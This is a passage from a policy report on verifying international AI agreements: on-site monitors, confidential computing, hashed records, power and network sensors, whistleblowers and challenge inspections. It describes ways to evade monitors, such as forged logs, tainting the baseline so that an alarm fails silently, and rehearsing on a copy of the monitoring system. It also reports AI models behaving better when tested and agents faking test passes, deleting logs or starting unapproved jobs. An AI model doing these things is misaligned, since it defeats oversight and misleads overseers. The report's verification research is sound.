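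This gate would be useful for monitoring releases and guarding against theft, but not for enforcing a limit on training. A missile was no threat until it left Votkinsk, whereas a developer can train a forbidden model and use it for research without moving it out of the building. To detect training, the mission would need meters inside the building, on the cables between groups of chips, to pick up the heavy traffic typical of training. The United Nations' scientific advisers suggest fitting existing data centres with tamper-detecting meters for power and bandwidth, which would report measurements without exposing the computation. Because such meters can't show what the chips were computing, the mission would still need something like the right to open canisters. The random checks of chip time described above would fill that role.

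### Inspectors who live on site

American nuclear power plants give inspectors much more access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. Its rules entitle them to the same immediate access as a regular employee once they have passed the usual security and radiation checks, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. Unlike the inspectors at Votkinsk, a resident who walks the same corridors every week can notice that a repair is overdue or that a control room is unusually quiet.

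An AI mission would benefit from the kind of familiarity that nuclear inspectors have with their plants, especially in a large data centre where work changes daily. But nuclear inspectors work for their own country's regulator, which can shut the plant, and the operator isn't worried that they will pass its designs to a foreign competitor. A host state is unlikely to give foreign monitors the same access as an employee. It might reasonably let them live nearby and visit the machine halls without notice, but keep them out of the offices where researchers discuss new methods. Monitors who stay for years may also become too friendly with the staff, so the mission should rotate them between sites.

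### Letting code look instead of people

A human monitor who reads a secret can't be made to forget it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that computer code is safer, because both sides can write it to keep only the agreed result and can inspect every line. This is the aim of privacy-preserving computation.

Suppose monitors want to know how often a developer's model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. They have 400 test questions, which are themselves dangerous to publish and which the developer could train its model to pass if it saw them. The developer won't hand over the weights. The two sides could proceed as follows:

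1. They write a short program together. It puts the 400 questions to the model, marks the answers and reports one number, the count of harmful answers.
2. Both sides read the program and record its hash, so that neither can alter it unnoticed.
3. They load it onto a chip that supports confidential computing, a hardware feature that stops even the machine's owner from reading what the chip is working on.
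4. The chip issues a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and both sides check it against the hash.
5. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the mission sends in the encrypted questions. Only a chip running the agreed program can unlock them.
6. The program reports, say, 31 harmful answers out of 400, then erases everything else.

The program's score, a number from 0 to 400, carries less than nine bits of information. A terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so even if the monitors had secretly rigged the program to leak the weights through its score, they would need roughly a trillion runs. Repeated questions can still reveal smaller secrets. If monitors ask for the total computing used by all jobs, and then for the total without job 17, they can subtract to find how much job 17 used. The mandate should therefore limit the number of runs and fix the questions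 in advance.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, has already run a demonstration with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which the parties inspected the code and then ran it on private data from several organisations. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing. Harack thinks developers and government institutes could use the method at scale now for commercial models.

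Confidential computing is not ready to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Chip designers built it for business customers, and Harack warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by either country. It also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. China would have to believe a statement signed with a key inside an American company's chip, and American monitors would have the same difficulty trusting a Chinese one.

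Harack proposes a data centre that both sides guard. The developer's own chips would produce cryptographic commitments as they worked, which are short codes that fix what the data were without revealing them. The developer would later bring the data to the shared site, where agreed software would check them against the commitments and report only whether the developer had followed the rules. Such a system would need several more years of research and engineering. Experts consulted by the United Nations' advisers disagreed widely about building verification into the chips themselves. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

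A mission that started in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on people, covered records and simple meters, with confidential computing for tests on commercial models. Baker offers some encouragement, noting that governments accepted inspectors physically close to nuclear secrets and that the strongest inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

### Talking to staff

Interviews need no new technology, but employees have to feel safe enough to speak. Chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff only with the inspected state's representatives present. This protects secrets, but employees know that their government is listening. Iraq shows that a formal right to private interviews may achieve little. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without a government observer, inside or outside the country. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had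 asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted their terms, according to chief inspector Hans Blix.

Monitors should hold interviews away from the developer's offices, in rooms the mission rents or at a neutral state's embassy. No manager or official should attend, though employees could bring their own lawyer. The developer could give everyone a list of off-limits subjects, such as unreleased model designs, and an employee could decline a question by pointing to the list. Monitors would then record that the question went unanswered and look for another way to settle it.

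Choosing interviewees by lot would protect employees better than a promise of confidentiality. If monitors interview 20 people every quarter, for an hour each, the developer can't easily tell who mentioned a skipped safety test. Monitors should also wait before following up a tip, and ask for a broad set of records that includes the relevant one. This avoids the problem with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, under which a request to confirm a remark can reveal that somebody made it.

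The host state should make it illegal to punish employees for answering questions within the monitors' mandate, and should promise not to prosecute those answers as espionage or theft of trade secrets. A developer that dismisses an employee within a year of an interview should have to explain the decision to the joint commission. A Chinese engineer talking to an American monitor, or the reverse, may still doubt these protections, so monitors should use interviews mainly to decide where to look and should never treat silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

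### Monitors as a security risk

A foreign team near a model's weights is a security risk even if every member is honest, because a spy could steal a monitor's pass or tamper with their laptop. Developers may not be well prepared. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal insider. Several companies have tightened their security since, but monitors from a rival power would be harder to guard against than gangs or insiders.

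The simplest precaution is to keep monitors away from the weights. On a first mission, they could check most claims using only hashes, job records and meter readings. When monitors need to examine code or run a test on the weights, an engineer could type the commands for them at a terminal in a locked room with no outside connection. Two monitors from different countries should be present, and both sides should keep a recording of the screen. Monitors would leave their phones outside and take away only a page of notes that the developer had checked for secrets. If the two sides disagreed about a sentence, they could seal the page on site until the outside arbitrator ruled.

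The monitors' equipment needs checking too. When the Soviet monitoring buildings arrived at the airport, American officials inspected them before letting them go on to Magna. For an AI mission, the monitors could bring two identical copies of each meter, let the developer choose one to take apart, and install the other. The developer would have good reason to think the installed meter wasn't bugged, and the monitors would know nobody had tampered with it before it went in.

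The mission's headquarters would also be a target for theft, since it would hold records from several competing developers. The mission should keep detailed records at the site they came from, in a safe that needs a key from each side, and send only findings to headquarters. A thief who broke into headquarters would then find little more than the two governments had already received.

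## Can monitors trust evidence from systems the developer controls?

A developer's job register is a file that the developer's software writes on machines the developer runs. If somebody has falsified the file, even a careful reading may not reveal the falsification. Monitors need at least some evidence that the developer could not have altered, and they need to know how far each finding depends on such evidence.

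### How evidence can mislead

A developer can mislead monitors without lying, by handing over reassuring test reports and withholding an unfavorable one. The model it tested may differ from the one its staff use, perhaps because they later retrained it or removed a safeguard. Its register may describe every listed job accurately but omit another. The forbidden work may also take place in a building it never declared.

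Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sort such problems into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A cheat will presumably choose the route that monitors are least likely to notice, so the mission's chance of detecting a breach is about as good as its chance on the weakest of the four. Verifying every job in a declared data centre would achieve little if the state could easily hide another one.

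Monitors can also go wrong when the developer is honest. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Assessors can often catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better than watching a model's actions alone, and that it generally, but not always, works on the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this ability to monitor a model's reasoning is "fragile" and that technical and commercial pressures could end it. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

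AI agents can also leave false records that no human ordered. An agent might delete a log to save space, or record a test as passed without running it. METR found that agents at four developers could plausibly start running without humans knowing, so a developer's sincere declaration could omit a job the developer doesn't know about. That job could be just as dangerous as one hidden deliberately.

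### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each using a different kind of evidence. Any one layer, if fully developed, could address all four questions by itself. The researchers considered only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so most of the layers could miss a dangerous job that uses only a few dozen chips.

| Layer | How it would work | What is missing |
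|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips record what they run and sign the record | Secure designs, and possibly new chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and monitors compare it with the declared work | Suitable devices, and methods for analysing the data |
| Power and other physical sensors | Meters show how hard the chips worked, and trusted computers repeat some declared jobs | Sensors in large numbers, and reliable ways to spot faked work |
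| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations in confidence | Evidence of how often they would come forward |
| Interviews | Monitors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Evidence of how well employees can lie |
| National intelligence | States use their own satellites, intercepts and informants | A way for other states to check the results |

Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, and they already have intelligence agencies. The technical layers need much more work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around these layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, relies partly on interviews with 18 experts.

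In a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and coauthors judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They rated a system for detecting AI emergencies only "maybe" verifiable even then, and expected limited success with AI-enabled weapons.

Harack and his co-authors made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, which a treaty might also have to cover. A mission limited to large commercial data centres would have an easier task and might not need the full five years.

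### Fixing the records in advance

Monitors can stop a developer from rewriting its records by collecting a hash of each record when the developer creates it. Because a hash doesn't reveal the record's contents, a developer can hand over millions of hashes without giving away its secrets.

The timing is essential. If a developer could wait until monitors asked about a particular job, it could spend the night writing a convincing record of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from MIRI, therefore separates the capture of evidence from its examination:

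1. Simple devices on the network cables hash the data passing through and send only the hashes to the monitors.
2. The developer keeps the data in its own building.
3. The monitors choose hashes at random and ask for the data behind them.
4. The developer enters the data into a sealed computing room on site, where several independently made computers repeat the work.
5. The room releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

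A hash shows that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the record was true. A developer could hash a record of a job that never ran. Cankaya therefore takes the hashes from the network traffic itself instead of from the developer's description of it. The parties should also treat missing data as a failed check, because otherwise a developer could avoid every awkward request by claiming that a disk had failed.

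*Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* proposes a way to verify a training run without revealing the model's design. The developer would commit to a training plan before starting, and a device that the auditor trusts would observe the network during the run. A mathematical proof would then show that the run had followed the plan. The proposal still has thirteen open problems, so a mission starting soon could not depend on it.

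### Repeating a random sample of the work

Suppose a developer's log divides a month's work into 1,000 segments of equal size, and 10 of them are false. Monitors choose 100 segments at random and rerun them on computers they trust. The first false segment has a 900/1,000 chance of being left out of the sample. If it is left out, the second has an 899/999 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.35, so the monitors find at least one false segment with probability 0.65. If they check 300 segments, the probability rises to 0.97. If only one segment were false, 100 checks would find it with probability 0.1.

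Repeating 300 segments out of 1,000 would take nearly a third as much computing as the original work. Cankaya thinks the whole verification system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Smaller segments would greatly reduce the computing needed, because the number of checks depends mainly on what share of the work is false and very little on how much work there is. If the log divides the same month into 100,000 segments and 1% of the work is still false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment while repeating only 0.3% of the work.

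These figures assume that monitors always recognise a false segment when they repeat it. But two honest runs of the same job can give slightly different results, so monitors have to tolerate small differences. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might be able to fake results without doing the computation, and that catching this takes further tests. If monitors recognise a false segment only half the time, their chance of success with 100 checks in the first example falls from 0.65 to 0.40.

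Monitors also cannot detect unlogged work by sampling the log. They could repeat all 1,000 logged segments, find every one accurate and still miss another that the developer left out. They need an independent estimate of the total work the chips did.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Power meters can provide a rough estimate of this kind. Suppose monitors use meters to estimate the month's total chip time at a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips to within 2%. That leaves an uncertainty of 1.44 million chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed earlier. The meters could therefore help monitors check a limit of 10²⁶ operations, but not one of 10²⁴. To reduce the error, monitors might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors across the world's data centres.

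Power use can also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 23.4 hours of recordings. He fitted software only to recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and writing answers), so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. One test day included 188 bursts of hidden training, each mixed in with permitted work and lasting no more than four minutes. The software detected every burst, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

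Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies whose classifiers learned from examples of training. The classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time, but one's detection rate fell as low as 43% against a disguise it had not learned to recognise. Kimpson's own method doesn't require monitors to predict every disguise, though he did not test it against that one or against an operator who studies the detector and adapts.

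The method's main weakness is the set of recordings that define permitted work, because monitors have to make them on the developer's chip. If they leave out one kind of permitted work, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does it, so the mistake is obvious. If the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, the alarm can fail without anyone noticing. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold hid the best-disguised training run completely. The software still caught undisguised training, so a test that used only undisguised training would have suggested that it was working.

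Kimpson concludes that monitors should witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the alarm with known training that is as hard to detect as the training they fear. A mission could easily add these steps to its procedures.

Scaling up will be harder, since Kimpson used one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor that gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, monitors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine readings from many chips or act only on alarms that last much longer. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which is a reason to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

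Network taps could give monitors more detail than power meters can. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that uses passive splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable without electronics. Each side can process its copy of the signal on its own equipment, so neither has to trust the other's chips. A small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration device in a few months.

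Fitting taps throughout a data centre would take much longer. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya notes that splitting the light may weaken the signal so much that it needs amplifying, and questions whether manufacturers could make enough taps with sufficient capacity in time. He suggests starting with a demonstration on chips that only answer users' questions. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of tap, already exists. According to its page, Amodo has graded 17 strands of engineering work that the approach requires, and only four were active.

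### Chips that record their own work

Monitors would get the most direct view of a chip's work from the chip itself. Many chips already have secure boot, which is meant to stop them from starting with unapproved basic software. The approved software could keep a signed record of every job, so monitors would not have to infer the chip's work from its power use or network traffic.

Chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. A developer that wanted to cheat would also have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to experiment on them.

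Engineers can't always fix flaws in chips with a software update. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, which is far more than any government is likely to spend on verification. For the next few years, monitors should probably use chip records only to check other evidence.

Some researchers want chips that block forbidden work. Whoever controls such a feature could switch off a data centre, so it fits badly with a mission that depends on consent. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the monitored party issues the regular licences that chips need to run. Monitors could not block licences, but they would see every one, so they could notice if chips at an undeclared site were requesting them.

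### Whistleblowers

Hundreds of people work on a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Not all of them would know about a breach, but anyone who did could report it.

Suppose 50 employees know about a forbidden training run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only five know, it falls to 10%. The 2% is a guess, and employees who know each other will not decide independently. Still, a developer would have reason to keep the group small, and whistleblowing may become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues point out that some people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centres and supervise the systems. They also raise the possibility of requiring AI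 systems that work as engineers to be trained to report violations, though a developer's staff could remove that training.

An engineer may know about a training run without knowing that the company failed to declare it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. Employees would also meet monitors regularly in person, so that an employer could not easily keep a potential whistleblower away from them. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Monitors would need to check reports before acting on them, because rewards may attract false accusations.

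Whistleblowers can be particularly useful when a developer has a good reason to hide a design. Redwood Research's *Proposal for Tracking Architecture on Monitorability* would have developers report roughly how much reasoning their models can do without writing it down. Outsiders might be able to verify these reports without seeing how the models work, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to flag false reports.

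A government that ordered a breach could assign it to a few loyal people and watch them closely. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a company deceiving its own government than a secret state programme.

### What states can find out for themselves

A state can look at satellite images, intercept messages and recruit informants without the monitored party's permission. Arms control negotiators call the first two national technical means. A developer can do little to control the evidence from any of these sources. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

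States with small intelligence services might rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would be eager to expose the other. But each would also have a reason to exaggerate and could refuse to publish its evidence, saying it had to protect a source, which would leave the smaller states to decide whom to believe.

The Oxford report concludes that intelligence can reveal the broad shape of a state's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute. Because states can disguise buildings, Baker and colleagues count satellite images as only a supplement. They observe, however, that hiding a large data centre tends to involve more money and more people, which creates more chances for somebody to reveal it. Suppliers' records may also help, as they did when UN inspectors traced Iraq's imports of material for growing bacteria.

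*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, including public sources. The agency's software gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, and updates them twice a day for analysts to review. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar public database for AI without asking any government or developer. More voluntary reporting, however, would depend on developers' willingness.

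An AI mission could use such a database to decide which declarations to examine first. It could also accept tips from governments, as long as it gave them only the agreed reports in return. Otherwise the host state could reasonably complain, as Iraq did, that the monitors were working for foreign spies.

### How much do several checks add?

Suppose three independent checks have chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 of detecting a particular breach. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.21, so the chance that at least one detects it is 0.79. Together, the three checks would exceed the 0.67 chance of detection required for deterrence in the earlier example, although none would do so alone.

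However, the checks might not be independent. Monitors could examine the developer's job register, compare it with the developer's network logs and repeat some of the listed jobs. If the developer has forged the underlying data well enough, all three checks will fail. The table shows what happens if each check keeps the same average detection rate as before but can succeed only when the data are genuine.

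| Chance that forged data defeat all three checks | Chance that at least one check detects the breach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |

In the row for 0.4, for example, the data are genuine 60% of the time. The best check must therefore succeed 83% of the time on genuine data to keep its average rate of 0.5, and the other two must succeed 67% and 50% of the time. At least one of the three succeeds 97% of the time when the data are genuine, so the overall success rate is 0.97 × 0.6, or 0.58. In the last row, the best check always succeeds on genuine data, so the other two add nothing.

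A mission would therefore gain more from one meter it installed itself than from several new ways to analyse the developer's logs. Different kinds of checks can also strengthen each other. A developer needs skilled people to tamper with a meter, and one of them may become a whistleblower. Kimpson cites related research in which power readings gave monitors a much tighter upper bound on hidden computing once they could also rerun the declared work.

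But a breach could happen at a site that none of the three checks cover. If the checks give monitors a 0.79 chance of finding a breach in a declared data centre, but the chance of finding a hidden data centre is only 0.1, a cheat may build a hidden one. A fourth check at the declared site would then barely improve the chance of catching the cheat. The mission should spend any additional money on finding undeclared sites, unless building one is so expensive that nobody would try.

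### How much assurance can an audit give?

Two auditors may both report that a developer kept its promise, even if one only read the documents and the other looked for forgeries. Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for AI audits to show readers how much confidence a conclusion deserves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the highest level, AAL-4, at which auditors would inspect facilities at short notice, verify the hardware, test some of it to destruction and monitor continuously for signs that the developer was deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues say this is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

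Rival governments would want something close to AAL-4, because each would worry about that kind of deception. At lower levels, auditors have to take more on trust, which may be acceptable for a company's own board but would be a poor basis for a government's decision to restrain its own developers.

A first mission could still do parts of an AAL-4 audit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspections as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and can't show what happens between visits. Monitors could also take apart a few randomly chosen chips or meters. Fully verifying the hardware would be much harder while chip security remains weak, and nobody has shown that continuous monitoring can reliably detect deception across a whole data centre.

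The mission should give each finding its own level of assurance. For example, it might have strong evidence that no chips had left a building, moderate evidence that the declared training run was the right size, and only the developer's word that a safeguard was active during internal use. A government that received a single verdict of "limit kept" would not know which of these findings to rely on.

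### Could monitors catch a developer that means to cheat?

Sceptics can argue that monitoring by consent only confirms what honest developers say. A dishonest developer would agree only to checks it expected to pass, and it controls the building where monitors carry them out. The 2025 Oxford judgement that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing supports this view. So does Kimpson's silent failure, in which the alarm seemed to work but had learned not to respond to what it was meant to detect.

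Cankaya argues for layered checks on the grounds that a party cheating on an agreement wants to avoid notice. Unlike an open attacker, who can try again after each failure, a secret one may have to stop after a single mistake. It must defeat every layer at once for as long as the forbidden work continues. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching it each month, they would have an 88% chance of catching it within six months.

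The assumption of independence is again too generous, because a flaw that defeats a meter one month would probably defeat it the next. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could secretly practise on a copy of the monitoring system, then use only the methods that worked. Monitors could reduce this risk by changing their equipment and methods at irregular intervals, although the developer would want time to inspect each new device.

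A developer might also disguise cheating as an ordinary fault. A hash can fail to match because a cosmic ray has flipped one bit in a computer's memory. Suppose monitors repeat 10,000 pieces of work a day. If one honest piece in 100,000 fails to match, they will see one false mismatch every ten days on average and can investigate each thoroughly. If one in 1,000 fails, they will see ten a day, and a real breach could easily pass as another malfunction. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the usual error rate before relying on the system, and to agree on how to distinguish a fault from cheating.

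For the next few years, the sceptics are probably right that monitors could not trust evidence from a powerful state that is determined to cheat and has planned for it. A mission starting in 2027 would not have secure chips or tested network taps, and it could not rule out a well-hidden data centre. Governments should not accept limits on the strength of such a mission alone if secret violations by the other side would be disastrous for them.

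But many breaches would be less sophisticated. A company might exceed a limit under competitive pressure and hide this from its own government. A team might skip a test to meet a deadline, or an AI agent might start a job that nobody approved. The people involved would have much less time and expertise to forge consistent records, and they couldn't call on a state's security services. Early hashes, random checks, simple power meters and a safe way for staff to report violations would give monitors a reasonable chance of detecting such breaches.

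A developer can consent to monitoring equipment it doesn't control, which sceptics overlook. Once monitors have installed and sealed their own meter, they no longer depend entirely on the developer's honesty, even though the developer could still order them to remove it. A developer that offers documents and interviews but refuses every independent measurement has agreed to much weaker monitoring, so other governments should give little weight to its clean reports.

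## What can the mission do when access is refused or a breach is found?

Monitors who suspect that a developer has forged its logs can set deadlines, record what happened, refuse to vouch for the developer and alert governments that have promised to act. They cannot seize the original logs or stop a training run. The parties need to agree on the monitors' powers before any dispute, because a government whose developer is under suspicion has little reason to grant new ones.

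### Powers that need no force

The mission's simplest power is to set a deadline for each request. A developer can put off an open-ended request for weeks, but a deadline makes it clear whether the developer has complied. The mandate could allow three days to provide existing records and a week to repeat a job, so that monitors don't have to negotiate each deadline.

If the deadline passes, the monitors record a refusal, along with the exact request, the developer's reason and any alternative it offered. They should treat an incomplete answer as a refusal until the rest arrives. Otherwise a developer could stall by sending a little useless material at a time and claim to be cooperating. Over several months, the monitors may also see a pattern in the record, such as a developer that answers promptly about every hall except one.

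The parties can also agree on what monitors may infer when a developer refuses a request or leaves chip time unexplained. Under the model clause described earlier, monitors assume the worst about unexplained chip time when deciding whether to clear a developer, but never treat it as proof of a breach. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers are breaking a limit, and that 80% of violators and 10% of compliant developers would refuse a particular request. Then 40 violators and 95 compliant developers refuse, so a developer that refuses has about a 30% chance of being in breach. If the request would put valuable secrets at risk, and 40% of compliant developers refuse it while the violators' refusal rate stays the same, that chance drops below 10%. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of a breach when the request puts few secrets at risk.

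A mission can also certify that a developer has kept its commitments, and later withhold or suspend the certificate. The developer's government will contest a decision to suspend. A certificate that expires after 90 days unless the monitors renew it avoids that dispute, because the developer has to supply the evidence to keep it. The certificate matters only if somebody relies on it, for example a government that buys only from certified developers.

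Finally, the mission can report to the parties or the public, under the publication rules already described, and refer a serious case to governments that have agreed on their responses in advance. The agreement might let the other state demand extra visits after one unresolved refusal, or release that state from its own limit after a proven breach. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further, with sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of a forbidden project. In each case, the mission only reports the facts that trigger the response, and governments carry it out.

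### Challenge inspections, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the most detailed timetable for demanding access, in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the annex on challenge inspections. A state that suspects another of a breach can first ask for an explanation, due within ten days, or request an inspection immediately.

| Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|
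| Within 1 hour of the request | The OPCW's director-general acknowledges it; the request must give the size and type of the site and the grounds for suspicion, but the exact location can follow later |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty |
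| At least 12 hours before arrival | The director-general tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives at the point of entry, with no members from either state |
| By hour 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | It accepts the requested boundary or proposes another that includes it |
| By hour 36 | It brings the team to the site |
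| By hour 108 | It must give access, even if the two sides have spent up to 72 hours at the site arguing about the boundary |
| The next 84 hours | The team inspects, and can stay longer only if the inspected state agrees |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| Within 30 days of the inspection's end | The team submits its final report, after showing the inspected state a draft |

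An inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote to stop it, and neither of the two states involved may vote. The final report must also assess how much access the inspected state gave, so any obstruction is recorded alongside the findings. The Council then decides whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the requesting state did, the Council can consider charging it for the inspection.

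An AI mission would need faster access than the Chemical Weapons Convention provides at undeclared sites, where five days can pass between notice and access. A chemical plant may still hold traces of nerve agent by then, but a developer can delete a log in seconds. For most declared sites, the convention requires the host to bring inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours of their arrival and let them in after a briefing of at most three hours. Negotiators of an AI agreement could reasonably start from that shorter timetable.

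### Why nobody has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had instead asked for less formal missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and Britain. In November 2026 Britain again made a different request instead of requesting a challenge inspection. It accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

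A government that requests an inspection has to disclose some of its evidence, which may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the rival gets a clean report and may demand an inspection in return. A government has to take these risks itself because staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot start an investigation. The online magazine War on the Rocks also describes a habit of deciding by consensus at the OPCW and a reluctance to appear coercive.

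Some governments may also have doubted that the OPCW could handle challenge inspections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* quotes John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, calling these inspections "indispensable" in January 2002. He later said it would be "risky" to burden the OPCW before it had resolved its management problems.

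States remained reluctant to request challenge inspections even when the alternative was force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. An inspection might have settled doubts about one of the targets, though Syria could have obstructed it.

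The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, but practical obstacles remain. By the end of May 2025, 51 of its 193 members had not said where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had not provided any information on radio frequencies for the teams. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the organisation was also missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid.

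In a policy paper for the Arms Control Association, Masterson (2021) urged states to set a precedent by using challenge inspections. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid waiting for a precedent by giving each side a quota of, say, four short-notice visits a year and expecting it to use them all. A visit would then not imply an accusation, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk could have a missile canister opened without first alleging a violation.

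### North Korea, 1993 to 2009

IAEA inspections began in North Korea in May 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's analysis soon showed that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match its declared nuclear waste, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to visit two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused.

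In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection under a previously unused clause (International Peace Institute, 2010). North Korea refused again and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board also had the director-general report that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone missing, according to his briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993).

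Inspectors had never entered the two sites, but governments knew there was a serious discrepancy, and the refusal showed that North Korea would not let anyone resolve it. Governments did not learn how much plutonium North Korea had, and in 1994 it emptied its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that might have shown the amount.

The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but imposed no sanctions. The United States considered bombing the reactor, then negotiated a deal in October 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. Inspectors watched the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty and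 tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

Inspectors returned in 2007 under another deal. On 14 April 2009 North Korea told them it was ending all cooperation. The next day the inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras, and on 16 April they left the country, according to the IAEA (2009). North Korea also said it would restart all its nuclear facilities and reprocess spent fuel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. It tested a second bomb in May.

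The inspectors did their job in 1992 and 1993 by finding the discrepancy and reporting it promptly, but they could not prevent a bomb. North Korea's refusal exposed it but also kept the extent of its programme hidden. The freeze lasted longer than any demand for access had, partly because North Korea got something in return.

### Making consent costly to withdraw

The parties can't stop a host state from expelling monitors, but they can ensure that it loses something if it does. The first safeguard is standing consent, in which the host agrees to visits in advance, so that refusing one breaks a promise.

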